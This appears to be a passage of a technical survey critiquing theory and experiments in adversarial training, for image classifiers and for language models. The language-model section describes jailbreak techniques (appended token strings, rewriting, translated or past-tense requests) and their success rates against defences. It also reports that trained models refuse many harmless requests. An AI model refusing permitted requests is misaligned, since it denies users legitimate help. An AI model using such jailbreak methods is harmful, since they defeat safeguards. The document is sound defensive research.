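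When Xu and colleagues trained networks with up to 4.5 times the weight on the boundary error of the class "deer", that error fell but the standard error for deer rose. They introduced Remargin because of this failure, which the Gaussian model does not predict.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Average standard error | Worst-class standard error | Worst-class boundary error | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
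|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| FRL, Reweight | 16.0% | 22.5% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| FRL, Remargin | 16.9% | 24.9% | 50.6% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| FRL, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

The combination lowered the worst robust error by 13 points and average standard accuracy by 1.5 points. On a larger network, reweighting alone lowered the worst robust error from 78.8% to 76.8%, while the combination lowered it to 67.1%.

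In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran the combined method on other networks and tested them with AutoAttack. Starting from a TRADES network, FRL raised worst-class robust accuracy from 23.2% to 35.4% and lowered the average from 52.5% to 50.0%. When the starting network had also been trained with adversarial weight perturbation, worst-class accuracy rose by at most 3 points and the average fell by almost 10. The benefit of FRL therefore depends heavily on the starting network.

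### A population effect or a shortage of data

The theorem of Xu and colleagues assumes that the learner knows the distribution, so the disparity it describes would remain with unlimited data. A limited sample can also cause a disparity. In the example, if there is no adversary but noise in the learned weights reduces their cosine with $\theta$ to 2/3, $m$ falls from 3 to 2, and the standard errors with the best threshold are 4.8% and 12.1%. These equal the robust errors under attack in the table for the Gaussian model, so the two causes cannot be distinguished from test errors alone.

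Jin and colleagues found that, for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the class with the highest robust error on the training set can differ from the class with the highest robust error on the test set. If the disparity between classes were purely a population effect, each class would have the same robust error on both sets, apart from chance. At least part of the disparity therefore comes from the generalisation gap, which differs from class to class.

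They also found that fine-tuning with FRL, or with a later reweighting method, made the class accuracies on the two sets agree less. They attribute this to setting the weights based on training performance. That explanation does not quite fit the version of FRL that Xu and colleagues published, which sets the weights using held-out images. But the weights still act only through the training loss, and fitting a class's training images more closely does not necessarily improve accuracy on new ones.

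Training on much more data has not closed the gap between the worst class and the average. The TRADES network without extra images had an average robust accuracy of 52.5%, which is 29 points above its worst class. Two other networks that Jin and colleagues tested had trained with a million generated images. These networks averaged 61.0% and 63.3%, and their worst classes were 27 and 28 points lower. The comparison suggests that a shortage of images explains only a small part of the disparity, but it is imperfect because the architectures differ and the generator may do worse on some classes. The rest may be a population effect, though not necessarily the one in the theorem. For example, cats may look more like dogs than cars look like any other class.

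### Fresh inputs and altered copies

The method of Wang and colleagues has two parts. One trains on boundary samples with a tenth of the usual attack budget. Boundary samples are training images that the network classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under an attack with this smaller budget. This part is based on an experiment in which the strength of the attack on boundary samples hardly affected the network's final robustness but did affect its standard accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

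The other part is a penalty. Take two altered copies $a$ and $b$ of a training image, made by random cropping and mirroring, and attack both to get $a'$ and $b'$. The penalty measures the difference between

$$f\big(\lambda a'+(1-\lambda)b'\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda f(a)+(1-\lambda)f(b),$$

where $f$ gives the predicted probabilities and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It is a form of consistency regularisation, which penalises a network for giving different outputs on different versions of an image.

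Wang and colleagues use the Gaussian model to justify consistency regularisation. Their estimator is the self-training procedure of the previous section, applied to $n$ labelled examples and $m$ fresh unlabelled inputs. Their theorem is that the gap between standard and robust generalisation error grows as $\sqrt d/\log d$ and that order $\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs close it. But a gap between two error rates cannot grow this way, because it cannot exceed 1. The rate $\sqrt d/\log d$ actually describes the number of extra examples in the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues. The count of order $\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs comes from the theorem of Uesato and colleagues and is correct when the inputs are independent.

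In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say that practice instead uses $m=n$ and makes each "unlabelled" input by altering a training image, because the usual convention for comparing methods excludes extra data. The count does not survive this change. In the Gaussian model, suppose each copy equals the original plus new noise of standard deviation $\rho$, and there are $r$ copies of each example. A classifier fitted to the originals will label nearly all the copies correctly, so the label-weighted mean of the copies is

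$$\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{nr}}\,h ,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are vectors of standard normal numbers. As with the generator in the previous section that only adds noise to its one example, more copies shrink the last term but not the noise $g$ from the original sample.

In the earlier example with $d=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=4$, adding three fresh unlabelled inputs reduces the robust error from 82% to 0.2%, while adding exact copies of the labelled example leaves it at 82%, no matter how many are added.

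The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also covers algorithms that begin by altering their $n$ examples, so using the copies more cleverly cannot avoid this problem in general.

Altered copies can help when they use a true fact about the data. Suppose $\theta$ stays the same when mirrored, and the learner uses this fact. Mirroring an example then leaves the signal in place and moves the noise to other coordinates. Averaging one example with its mirror image is about as good as averaging two independent examples, and the robust error falls from 82% to about 9%. Further mirroring adds nothing. The cropping and mirroring that Wang and colleagues use produce at most 162 versions of a CIFAR-10 image. These versions carry useful information, since a mirrored cat is still a cat, but the theorem cannot be used to calculate how much.

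A second theorem concerns the penalty itself, with a squared loss and a budget that shrinks to zero. In that limit, for a smooth function $f$, the penalty becomes

$$\left(\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{(1-\lambda)-(1-\lambda)^k}{k!}\,\partial^kf(a)[\Delta,\dots,\Delta]\right)^2,\qquad\Delta=b-a ,$$

where $\partial^kf(a)[\Delta,\dots,\Delta]$ is the $k$-th derivative of $f$ in the direction $\Delta$. (The published statement defines $\Delta$ as the adversarial perturbation, but the proof uses the difference between the copies.) Wang and colleagues describe this as a penalty on derivatives of all orders, yet the sum starts at the second. The first derivative, which measures how much a small perturbation changes the output, is missing. A linear score $w^\top x$ therefore has a penalty of zero, however easy it is to attack.

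For a positive budget $\varepsilon$, the dual-norm identity gives a worst-case penalty of $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$ for the same linear score. Lowering this penalty limits how much an adversary can change the score. In the linear case, the entire robustness benefit therefore comes from this penalty, which disappears in the theorem's limit.

### Gains and ablations

The experiments are separate evidence for the method. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255:

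| Method | CIFAR-10, standard accuracy | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | CIFAR-100, standard accuracy | CIFAR-100, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 25.0% |
| Earlier consistency method | 83.4% | 47.7% | 58.5% | 25.4% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% | 58.5% | 25.7% |

The earlier consistency method compares predictions on two attacked copies without mixing them. Robust Alignment clearly improves on plain adversarial training, but its lead over the earlier method is no larger than the variation between runs. When Wang and colleagues added their method to ReBAT, a stronger published method, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.8% without an attack and from 50.7% to 51.7% under attack.

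The weaker attacks and the penalty each improved both accuracies on CIFAR-10 in an ablation, which removes parts of a method to measure their effects. This supports keeping both parts but does not test the Gaussian explanation. Testing it would require comparing altered copies with the same number of fresh unlabelled images.

### Checks for a reader

A method can work even if its link to the theorem is weak, but it is then unclear whether the theorem adds anything to the experiments.

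One can often check whether a theorem concerns the proposed algorithm by applying the algorithm to the theorem's own model. For FRL, this gives a prediction about reweighting that the experiment with deer contradicts. For Robust Alignment, it shows that the estimator in the Gaussian theorem involves neither an attack nor a penalty. That model also lacks the conflict between accuracy and robustness that the method is meant to reduce, because for large $d$ the weights $w=\theta$ have almost no standard or robust error.

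Some Gaussian theorems do not distinguish the method they are used to justify from its rivals. The theorem of Wang and colleagues would support any consistency method equally well. The model of Xu and colleagues has only two classes, so it cannot be used to distinguish their explanation from that of *DAFA* (2024), which attributes the disparity to confusion between similar classes and therefore leads to different weights, based on the distances between classes.

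Jin and colleagues' theorem has the same weakness. It bounds the worst-class robust error using the spectral norm of the confusion matrix, which records how often the network mistakes each class for each other class on the attacked training set. They penalise this norm as an alternative to reweighting. For ten classes, the spectral norm and the worst-class training error are always within a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ of each other, so the bound would also support reweighting, up to that factor. Their experiments provide better evidence for the penalty. Starting from the same TRADES network, training with the penalty reached 36.3% on the worst class and 53.5% on average, compared with 35.4% and 50.0% for FRL.

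FRL and Robust Alignment do not depend on the details of the theorems used to justify them. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) also study Gaussian classes with unlimited data, but with equal covariances. They find that robustness creates no disparity when the classes are equally common and increases it when one is rarer. In one of their examples, the rarer class's standard error rises from below 0.1% to 50%. FRL would be the same algorithm under either theorem, because it measures the errors and corrects them whatever their cause. Robust Alignment would still use the same copies of each image if its theorem required $d$ fresh inputs instead of $\sqrt d$. The thresholding filters of Schmidt and colleagues did depend on the theory behind them, which correctly implied that the filters would help on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

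## Adversarial training of language models

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful response anyway. Adversarial training searches for such prompts during training and teaches the model to refuse them.

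### Refusal as the target

An image classifier should give a perturbed image the same label as the original. A chat model should avoid a harmful response whatever the prompt looks like, so the loss compares a harmful response $y$ with a refusal $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, the loss on a prompt $x$ is, apart from weights on the two terms,

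$$\ell=\log p(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x+\delta),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a response. The adversary chooses $\delta$ to raise this loss, and training lowers it. A model that refused everything would do well by this measure, so a second term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to what it was before.

Tokens are discrete, so they cannot be changed by small amounts, and searching through them is slow. Continuous adversarial training instead uses projected gradient descent to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The perturbed vectors usually do not correspond to real tokens, so it is not obvious why this training should protect a model against prompts that people can type.

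### Prompts that the training set misses

Models that withstand optimised attacks can still fail when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap* attributes such failures to the gap between empirical and population robust risk, which arises because the training prompts cover the distribution poorly. The paper also cites Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning takes more data than standard learning.

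This diagnosis combines two problems, the robust generalisation gap and a mismatch between the training prompts and the distribution. The gap was defined at the start for a training set sampled at random from the distribution. If researchers write all the training prompts in plain English, a larger set written the same way will still contain no translations. More data of the same kind would shrink the gap but not the mismatch.

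The proposed remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), partly addresses both. It uses a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and responses jointly and so can take a fixed harmful response and sample prompts that might lead to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 for which an automatic judge rated the protected model's answers most harmful. They then trained that model on the resulting 1,600 prompts using continuous adversarial training. The diffusion model can add information because it has learned from text outside the safety data, unlike an image generator fitted only to the classifier's own training set.

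#### The bound and its proof

Let $q(x\mid y)$ be the natural distribution of prompts given a harmful response $y$, and $p_{\mathrm{diff}}(x\mid y)$ the generator's version of it. The population risk $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ averages the worst-case loss over prompts from $q$, and $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$ averages it over prompts from the generator. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of prompts. In this subsection, $\varepsilon$ is the average of that distance over harmful responses, not the perturbation budget. If the worst-case loss $\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

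$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon .$$

The proof takes two lines. For a fixed response $y$,

$$\Big|\sum_x\big(q(x\mid y)-p_{\mathrm{diff}}(x\mid y)\big)\,\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y)\Big|\le M\sum_x\big|q(x\mid y)-p_{\mathrm{diff}}(x\mid y)\big|=2M\,\mathrm{TV}(y),$$

and averaging $\mathrm{TV}(y)$, the total-variation distance for that response, over $y$ gives $2M\varepsilon$.

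The second line holds only if both risks average over the same responses. The main text defines $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ over all natural prompt-response pairs, but the appendix, which contains the proof, restricts both risks to harmful responses. Under the main text's definition, the bound would be false. A perfect generator has $\varepsilon=0$, but the two risks would still differ because only one would include harmless conversations. The theorem therefore does not cover how the model treats harmless requests.

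Two risks between $-M$ and $M$ differ by at most $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1. This condition is hard to meet for long prompts. Suppose each token is one of two equally likely words and the generator picks the first 60% of the time. The distance is then 0.1 for one token, about 0.52 for 50 tokens and 0.85 for 200.

The theorem also leaves out several features of the actual training:

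- $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is an average over infinitely many generated prompts, while training uses 1,600 prompts built from about 100 responses. The difference between the two is a new robust generalisation gap, and the number of prompts does not appear in the bound. Sampling more prompts for each response would not make up for having few responses.
- Keeping 16 of every 1,000 prompts changes the distribution. Even with a perfect generator, the kept prompts come from a region with a natural probability of about 0.016. Their distribution is then at a distance of about 0.984 from the natural one, and the bound becomes $1.97M$.
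- The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so there may be no finite $M$. The paper points out that one can clip the loss. In its experiments, however, it removes the loss thresholds of the earlier continuous method, because robustness improved without them.
- The adversary's radius in the experiments is $10^7$, which is practically unlimited. An exact adversary could turn the embeddings of any prompt into those of any other of the same length. The worst-case loss would then hardly depend on the prompt, and the generator would not matter. The choice of prompts matters in practice because the attack stops after 20 or 40 steps.

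#### What the training achieved

The researchers tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark, using five kinds of attack. The table shows the share of behaviours for which each attack succeeded on Llama3-8B. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both optimised prompts and perturbed embeddings.

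| Training | Optimised text | Rewriting by another model | Random alterations | Repeated sampling | Diffusion-sampled prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
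| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT lowers worst-case attack success to 36%, against 77% for the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B the figures are 18% and 75%. Differences this large cannot be explained by chance with 100 behaviours.

However, nearly all of the improvement is against diffusion-sampled prompts, an attack that uses the same sampling method as DAT's training data. Against the other four attacks, DAT does about as well as the older methods. The result shows that the training carries over to new harmful behaviours, but it is weaker evidence that the training carries over to new ways of phrasing them. The evaluation includes no translated or past-tense requests, although failures on such requests motivated the work. Some indirect evidence suggests that the sampled prompts reflect weaknesses that many models share. Prompts sampled for use against Llama3-8B worked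 on five other models much more often than optimised text did.

When the model is trained on the diffusion prompts without perturbations to their embeddings, random alterations succeed for 88% of behaviours. Similarly, ordinary training on the extra photographs used by Carmon and colleagues gave no robustness.

The main drawback of DAT is that the trained models refuse more harmless requests. Llama3-8B answers 66.0% of harmless requests before adversarial training and 46.4% after either DAT or continuous training. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test stays at 64% after DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowers the share of harmless requests answered from 74.8% to 46.4%, compared with 38.8% for MixAT and 54.4% for continuous training. DAT also lowers the model's accuracy from 78.9% to 77.3% on general knowledge and from 86.2% to 81.6% on an easy science test.

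As the number of training prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion-sampled attacks on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. The main comparison gives 32% for 16 prompts. The rate in this series may be lower because its models were more cautious, as they answered only about 40% of harmless requests. The paper takes the drop in attack success as evidence for its theorem, but adding prompts reduces sampling error, which the theorem does not include. A test of the theorem would vary the generator's quality and keep the number of prompts fixed.

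An experiment on the filter is also hard to relate to the theorem. Training on the 16 highest-ranked prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of diffusion-sampled attacks, and training on the 16 lowest-ranked stopped 39%. The theorem covers prompts that follow the generator's distribution, as 16 chosen at random would have, but the paper reports no such run. The success of the top-ranked prompts suggests that concentrating on dangerous prompts works better than matching the natural distribution.

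### Linear transformers as stand-ins

Real language models are too complicated to analyse exactly, so theorists study linear transformers, which keep the attention mechanism but drop its nonlinear step. They train these models on many small tasks. Each input contains labelled examples, called demonstrations, and a query whose label the model has to predict. Through in-context learning, the model adapts to a new task using the demonstrations, without any change to its parameters.

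In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) show that a single-layer transformer, adversarially trained on a variety of classification tasks, can robustly classify attacked queries in new tasks from unperturbed demonstrations. If large models behaved like this, a developer could adversarially train a model once, and users could adapt it with little effort. They also find that the approach reduces standard accuracy and requires many samples.

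Kumano continued this work alone in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. The earlier analysis allowed features of only two sizes and bounded the average margin under attack, which does not determine the error rate. The later paper allows any Gaussian means and covariance and analyses the error rate itself.

#### Why depth matters

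Each task in the later paper has two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\theta$ and covariance $\Sigma$, turned in a random direction. The transformer must infer the direction from $N$ demonstrations, then classify a query that an adversary has moved within an $\ell_2$ budget.

From the demonstrations it can compute the label-weighted mean $m$ and the matrix $A$ of average products between coordinates. In Kumano's construction, one layer produces a classifier with weights proportional to $m$. Every further layer allows one more multiplication by $A$, so $L$ layers can combine

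$$m,\;Am,\;\dots,\;A^{L-1}m .$$

The best robust weights, from the section on accuracy, are $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\theta$ before the rotation. No layer computes this inverse, but the combination only has to equal $1/(\lambda+\tau)$ at each noise variance $\lambda$ that occurs in a direction carrying signal. If $r$ different variances occur in those directions, a polynomial of degree $r-1$ can take the required value at each, so $L\ge r$ layers are enough.

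In the earlier example, $\theta=(2,\,0.4)$, the variances are 1 and 0.04, and the budget is 0.3. One layer gives the weights $\theta$, with a robust error of 3.8%. Two layers can produce

$$8.85\,\theta-7.92\,\Sigma\theta\approx(1.86,\,3.41),$$

which are the optimal weights, with a robust error of 2.4%.

The depth condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation with $d=100$ and $r=10$, a ten-layer transformer practically reached the optimum, but a two-layer one came close.

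#### Rates, accuracy and demonstrations

With suitable parameters, the transformer's robust error on every task exceeds the optimum by at most order $1/N$. The estimated weights improve more slowly, at rate $1/\sqrt N$, but near the optimum the excess error grows with the square of a small error in the weights. The constant in the $1/N$ bound depends on the dimension $d$, so the excess may not vanish when $N$ grows only in proportion to $d$.

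For a transformer that exactly minimises the empirical robust risk on $T$ training tasks, the bound on the excess is of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1N .$$

More tasks help the transformer learn the rule that all tasks share, and more demonstrations help it find the direction of the current task. In the bound, more of one cannot make up for too few of the other. Kumano also proves that gradient descent with very small steps reaches the optimum, but only for two layers and at most two variances, and when only one matrix is trained.

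If $r\ge2$, ordinary training does not lead to the robust rule, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. Adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy in this limit, as explained in the earlier sections.

Ordinary prediction needs one demonstration to come within a fixed distance of its optimum, while robust prediction needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ demonstrations to come within the same distance of its own. Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern for training examples.

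All tasks in this theory share the same $\theta$ and $\Sigma$, and a new task changes only the direction. Training fixes the coefficients of the polynomial, so the transformer can fail when the variances change. If the two-layer transformer from the example is given a task in which the larger variance is 1.5 instead of 1, the weight on the first coordinate becomes $2\,(8.85-7.92\times1.5)\approx-6.1$, which has the wrong sign, and the transformer misclassifies about 93% of unperturbed inputs. A deeper model trained on varied tasks might avoid this. Kumano acknowledges that the guarantees have not yet been extended to tasks with different means or covariances. For now, the theory supports the idea of transferable robustness only within one narrow family of tasks.

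### How long the training attacks should be

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses linear transformers to derive predictions about jailbreaks, then tests those predictions on real language models. The jailbreaks it studies append a string of tokens to a harmful request. Longer strings make stronger attacks, but finding them during training takes more compute.

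In the model, the labels are $y=w^\top x$, with a new random $w$ for each task. The adversary adds $M$ demonstrations to the $N$ original ones and may move the input of each by up to $\varepsilon$. Training uses $M_{\mathrm{train}}$ such demonstrations and testing uses $M_{\mathrm{test}}$. If the budget $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt d$ and the attacks are not much longer than the prompt, the robust risk of the trained transformer is at most of order

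$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\mathrm{test}}^2}{M_{\mathrm{train}}^4} .$$

The last term stays constant if $M_{\mathrm{train}}$ grows as $\sqrt{M_{\mathrm{test}}}$. By this reasoning, a model needs to train on only ten times as many adversarial tokens to withstand attacks a hundred times as long.

Fu and colleagues connect the model to language by representing each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Replacing one token with another then moves this vector by $\sqrt2$. That distance does not grow with vocabulary size, whereas the theorem assumes a budget that grows with the dimension. The goals also differ, since the adversary in the model tries to cause any large error, while a jailbreak is meant to produce a particular harmful answer.

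Their "robust generalisation bound" concerns how protection generalises to attacks of a different length, not the gap between a training sample and the distribution. This is a population analysis, because the transformer minimises an upper bound on the expected loss over all tasks.

#### Robustness by predicting less

The solution also suggests where the protection comes from. When all inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the trained transformer multiplies its estimate of $w^\top x$ by

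$$k=\left(\frac{N+M_{\mathrm{train}}+1+d}{N+M_{\mathrm{train}}}+\frac{\varepsilon^2dM_{\mathrm{train}}^2}{(N+M_{\mathrm{train}})^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

For $d=20$, $N=100$ and $\varepsilon^2=20$, $k$ is 0.83 without adversarial training, so the average prediction on unperturbed data is 83% of the true value. Training with five adversarial demonstrations lowers this to 47%. Training with 20 lowers it to 8%, and attacks then have little effect because the transformer hardly responds to its input.

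The bound cannot rule out this kind of robustness. A model that always predicts zero has a robust risk of $d/2$ under any attack, which is less than the bound because the bound's full form is never below $2d$. The corresponding failure in a language model would be refusing ordinary requests or answering them poorly, and experiments have to check for this separately.

#### Tests on five language models

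Fu and colleagues adversarially trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using adversarial strings of 5 to 50 tokens, and tested them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. Training with 20 tokens reduced the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took about 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens. The trained models were less useful than the originals, but a judge preferred their answers to those of an older reference model about half the time or more.

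When the test attack was the one used in training, its success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\mathrm{test}}}/M_{\mathrm{train}}$ at more than 0.7 for all five models. With the four other string attacks, the correlation was significant for only some models, and never for Llama-3-8B. Fu and colleagues attribute part of this to two of these attacks, which almost always failed after adversarial training and so left little variation to predict.

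Even the strong correlations do not test the square root, because the ratios $\sqrt{M_{\mathrm{test}}}/M_{\mathrm{train}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{test}}/M_{\mathrm{train}}$ have a correlation of 0.96 with each other over the 48 combinations of lengths used. Almost any data in which longer training attacks help and longer test attacks hurt would correlate with both ratios. Fitting the exponent, or comparing several exponents, would be a better test.

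Attacks that rewrite the whole request fit the theoretical model less well. One such attack succeeded on 84% of requests against the original Vicuna-7B and on 53% after adversarial training with five-token strings. Training with strings of 10 to 50 tokens gave success rates between 42% and 55%, with no clear trend. The theory concerns only the length of an added string, so it does not predict that longer training strings would help against these attacks.

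### Why perturbing embeddings might help

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, address the earlier puzzle of why perturbed embeddings should protect against real prompts. They put an embedding matrix $W$ in front of the linear transformer. During training, the adversary moves the embedded demonstrations by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time it moves $M$ of the $N$ original inputs by up to $\rho$, before the embedding. The robust risk is then at most of order

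$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+1 ,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much it stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest.

The bound falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, and Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why continuous adversarial training works. Their conclusion is open to doubt because a large $\varepsilon$ drives the predictions towards zero, as in the model of attack length, and the constant at the end of the bound allows for that.

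The other reason is that $\varepsilon$ has no fixed meaning when training can also change $W$. Suppose training doubles $W$ and divides the attention weights by four. Predictions on real inputs, attacked or not, stay the same, but a perturbation of the embeddings now has half the effect. Training could therefore lower the adversarial loss without making the model any more robust to real inputs. The bound shows the same dependence on scale. If all $d$ singular values equal $s$, the fraction becomes $d/(1+(\varepsilon/s)^4)$, which depends on $\varepsilon$ and $s$ only through their ratio.

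#### The regulariser and its test

The bound is large when some singular values are very large or very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on the spread of the singular values. They compared this method with plain continuous training on six language models under six attacks. The attack figures below are averages over the six attacks, and usefulness is the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's.

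| Model | Attack success, continuous | Attack success, with penalty | Usefulness, continuous | Usefulness, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 5.8% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.4% | 5.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 2.5% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 9.0% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 6.1% | 6.3% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

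Fu and Wang describe this as a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. That description fits Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, where attacks succeed less often and usefulness falls slightly, and arguably Vicuna and Mistral, where usefulness rises a great deal but attacks succeed somewhat more often. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma, the new method is either slightly worse on both averages or clearly worse on usefulness.

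The new method also gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, whereas plain continuous training gives it 0.5. A lower weight alone could make a model more useful and easier to attack, and both changes occurred in Vicuna and Mistral. Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1 on two models and found no clear trend. They suggest that the optimiser rescales the gradients and so cancels the change, but the penalty may also have little effect. A run with the weight at 0.1 and no penalty would help separate these explanations. The main experiments keep the radius $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, so they do not test the prediction that a larger radius gives more protection.

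## Testing simplified models against trained networks

Many simplified models predict that adversarial training raises the standard error, so this prediction alone is not enough to tell which of them describes trained networks. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) splits the squared error on unperturbed test images into bias and variance, measures how each changes with the training budget, and checks which simplified models produce the same two curves.

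### Bias and variance over training sets

Suppose one draws many training sets of the same size and trains a network on each. Let $f_T(x)$ be the vector of class probabilities that the network trained on the set $T$ gives for an input $x$, and let $\bar f(x)$ be its average over training sets. Let $y$ be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. For each test input, the average squared error splits exactly:

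$$\mathbb E_T\|y-f_T(x)\|^2=\underbrace{\|y-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_T\|f_T(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

The bias is the error of the average prediction across training sets, and the variance measures how much predictions differ from one training set to another. Both are averaged over test inputs.

Only one CIFAR-10 training set exists, so Yu and colleagues split its 50,000 images into two halves and trained a network on each. The results therefore describe networks trained on 25,000 images. On average, half the squared distance between the two networks' predictions equals the variance. Subtracting this variance estimate from the average squared error gives an estimate of the bias.

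Bias in this sense can come entirely from limited data, so it differs from approximation error. In the earlier regression example with noiseless labels and half as many examples as dimensions, the shortest weights that fit the data are on average half the true weights. The standard risk of 0.50 consists of a bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, even though the training error is zero. Both the bias and the variance would vanish with unlimited data.

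### Four properties of image networks

Yu and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 20/255. They also trained smaller residual networks on CIFAR-100 and on ten ImageNet classes, with budgets up to 16/255. One might expect the variance to fall as the budget grows, because adversarial training restricts the network. One might also expect it to rise, because the decision boundary has to bend around a larger region near each training input. Neither guess was right over the whole range. The networks had four properties in common:

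1. The bias rises steadily with $\varepsilon$.
2. The variance rises and then falls.
3. The variance peaks near the robust interpolation threshold, the smallest budget at which the robust training error exceeds 2%.
4. The bias is the larger part of the test risk.

The same properties appeared under $\ell_2$ attacks, in a similar decomposition of the cross-entropy loss, and when Yu and colleagues stopped training after 100 of the 200 epochs. At small budgets, early stopping lowered the variance but slightly raised the bias.

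Earlier research found a similar variance peak in ordinary training, at the width where a network can just fit its training set. Yu and colleagues suggest that raising the budget is like narrowing the network, since both make the training set harder to fit.

### Which simplified models have the same properties

Yu and colleagues applied the same test to two other ways of training on CIFAR-10 and to several artificial problems.

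| Setting | Bias rises | Variance rises, then falls | Peak at the threshold | Bias dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new Gaussian noise in every batch | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise added once before training | yes | no | no | yes |
| Box model, 5 dimensions or fewer | yes | no | no | yes |
| Box model, 10 dimensions or more | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Logistic regression, two Gaussian classes, $n=d=100$ | falls at first | yes | yes | yes |
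| Logistic regression, one reliable and many weak features, $n=150$, $d=100$ | falls at first | yes | yes | yes |

Training with new noise in every batch, a method called randomised smoothing, reproduces all four properties even though the noise does not adapt to the network. When the noise is added only once, bias and variance both rise steadily. Yu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation has to change during training but does not have to be adversarial. With fixed noise, the variance may keep rising because a large network can often fit a single noisy copy of each image exactly, so there may be no threshold at which it peaks. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of fixing the noise, because they also saved the fixed noisy images with JPEG compression.

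#### The box picture

A common illustration of adversarial training shows points of two classes in a plane, each surrounded by a small square, and a boundary that winds between the squares. To test this picture, Yu and colleagues drew 20 inputs from the square $[-1,1]^2$, labelled them by the sign of $x_1-x_2$, and left a gap between the classes. They trained a small network with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 0.5, and the variance rose with the budget over the whole range. They argue that larger squares force a more jagged boundary, whose shape depends heavily on which 20 inputs were drawn.

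In 10 or more dimensions, the same kind of problem has all four properties, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that a good simplified model has to be high-dimensional. However, they used ten examples per dimension, so the sample also grew, from 20 to at least 100. The same perturbation budget was also larger relative to the average $\ell_\infty$ distance from an input to the true boundary, which is about 0.39 in two dimensions and about 0.14 in 20.

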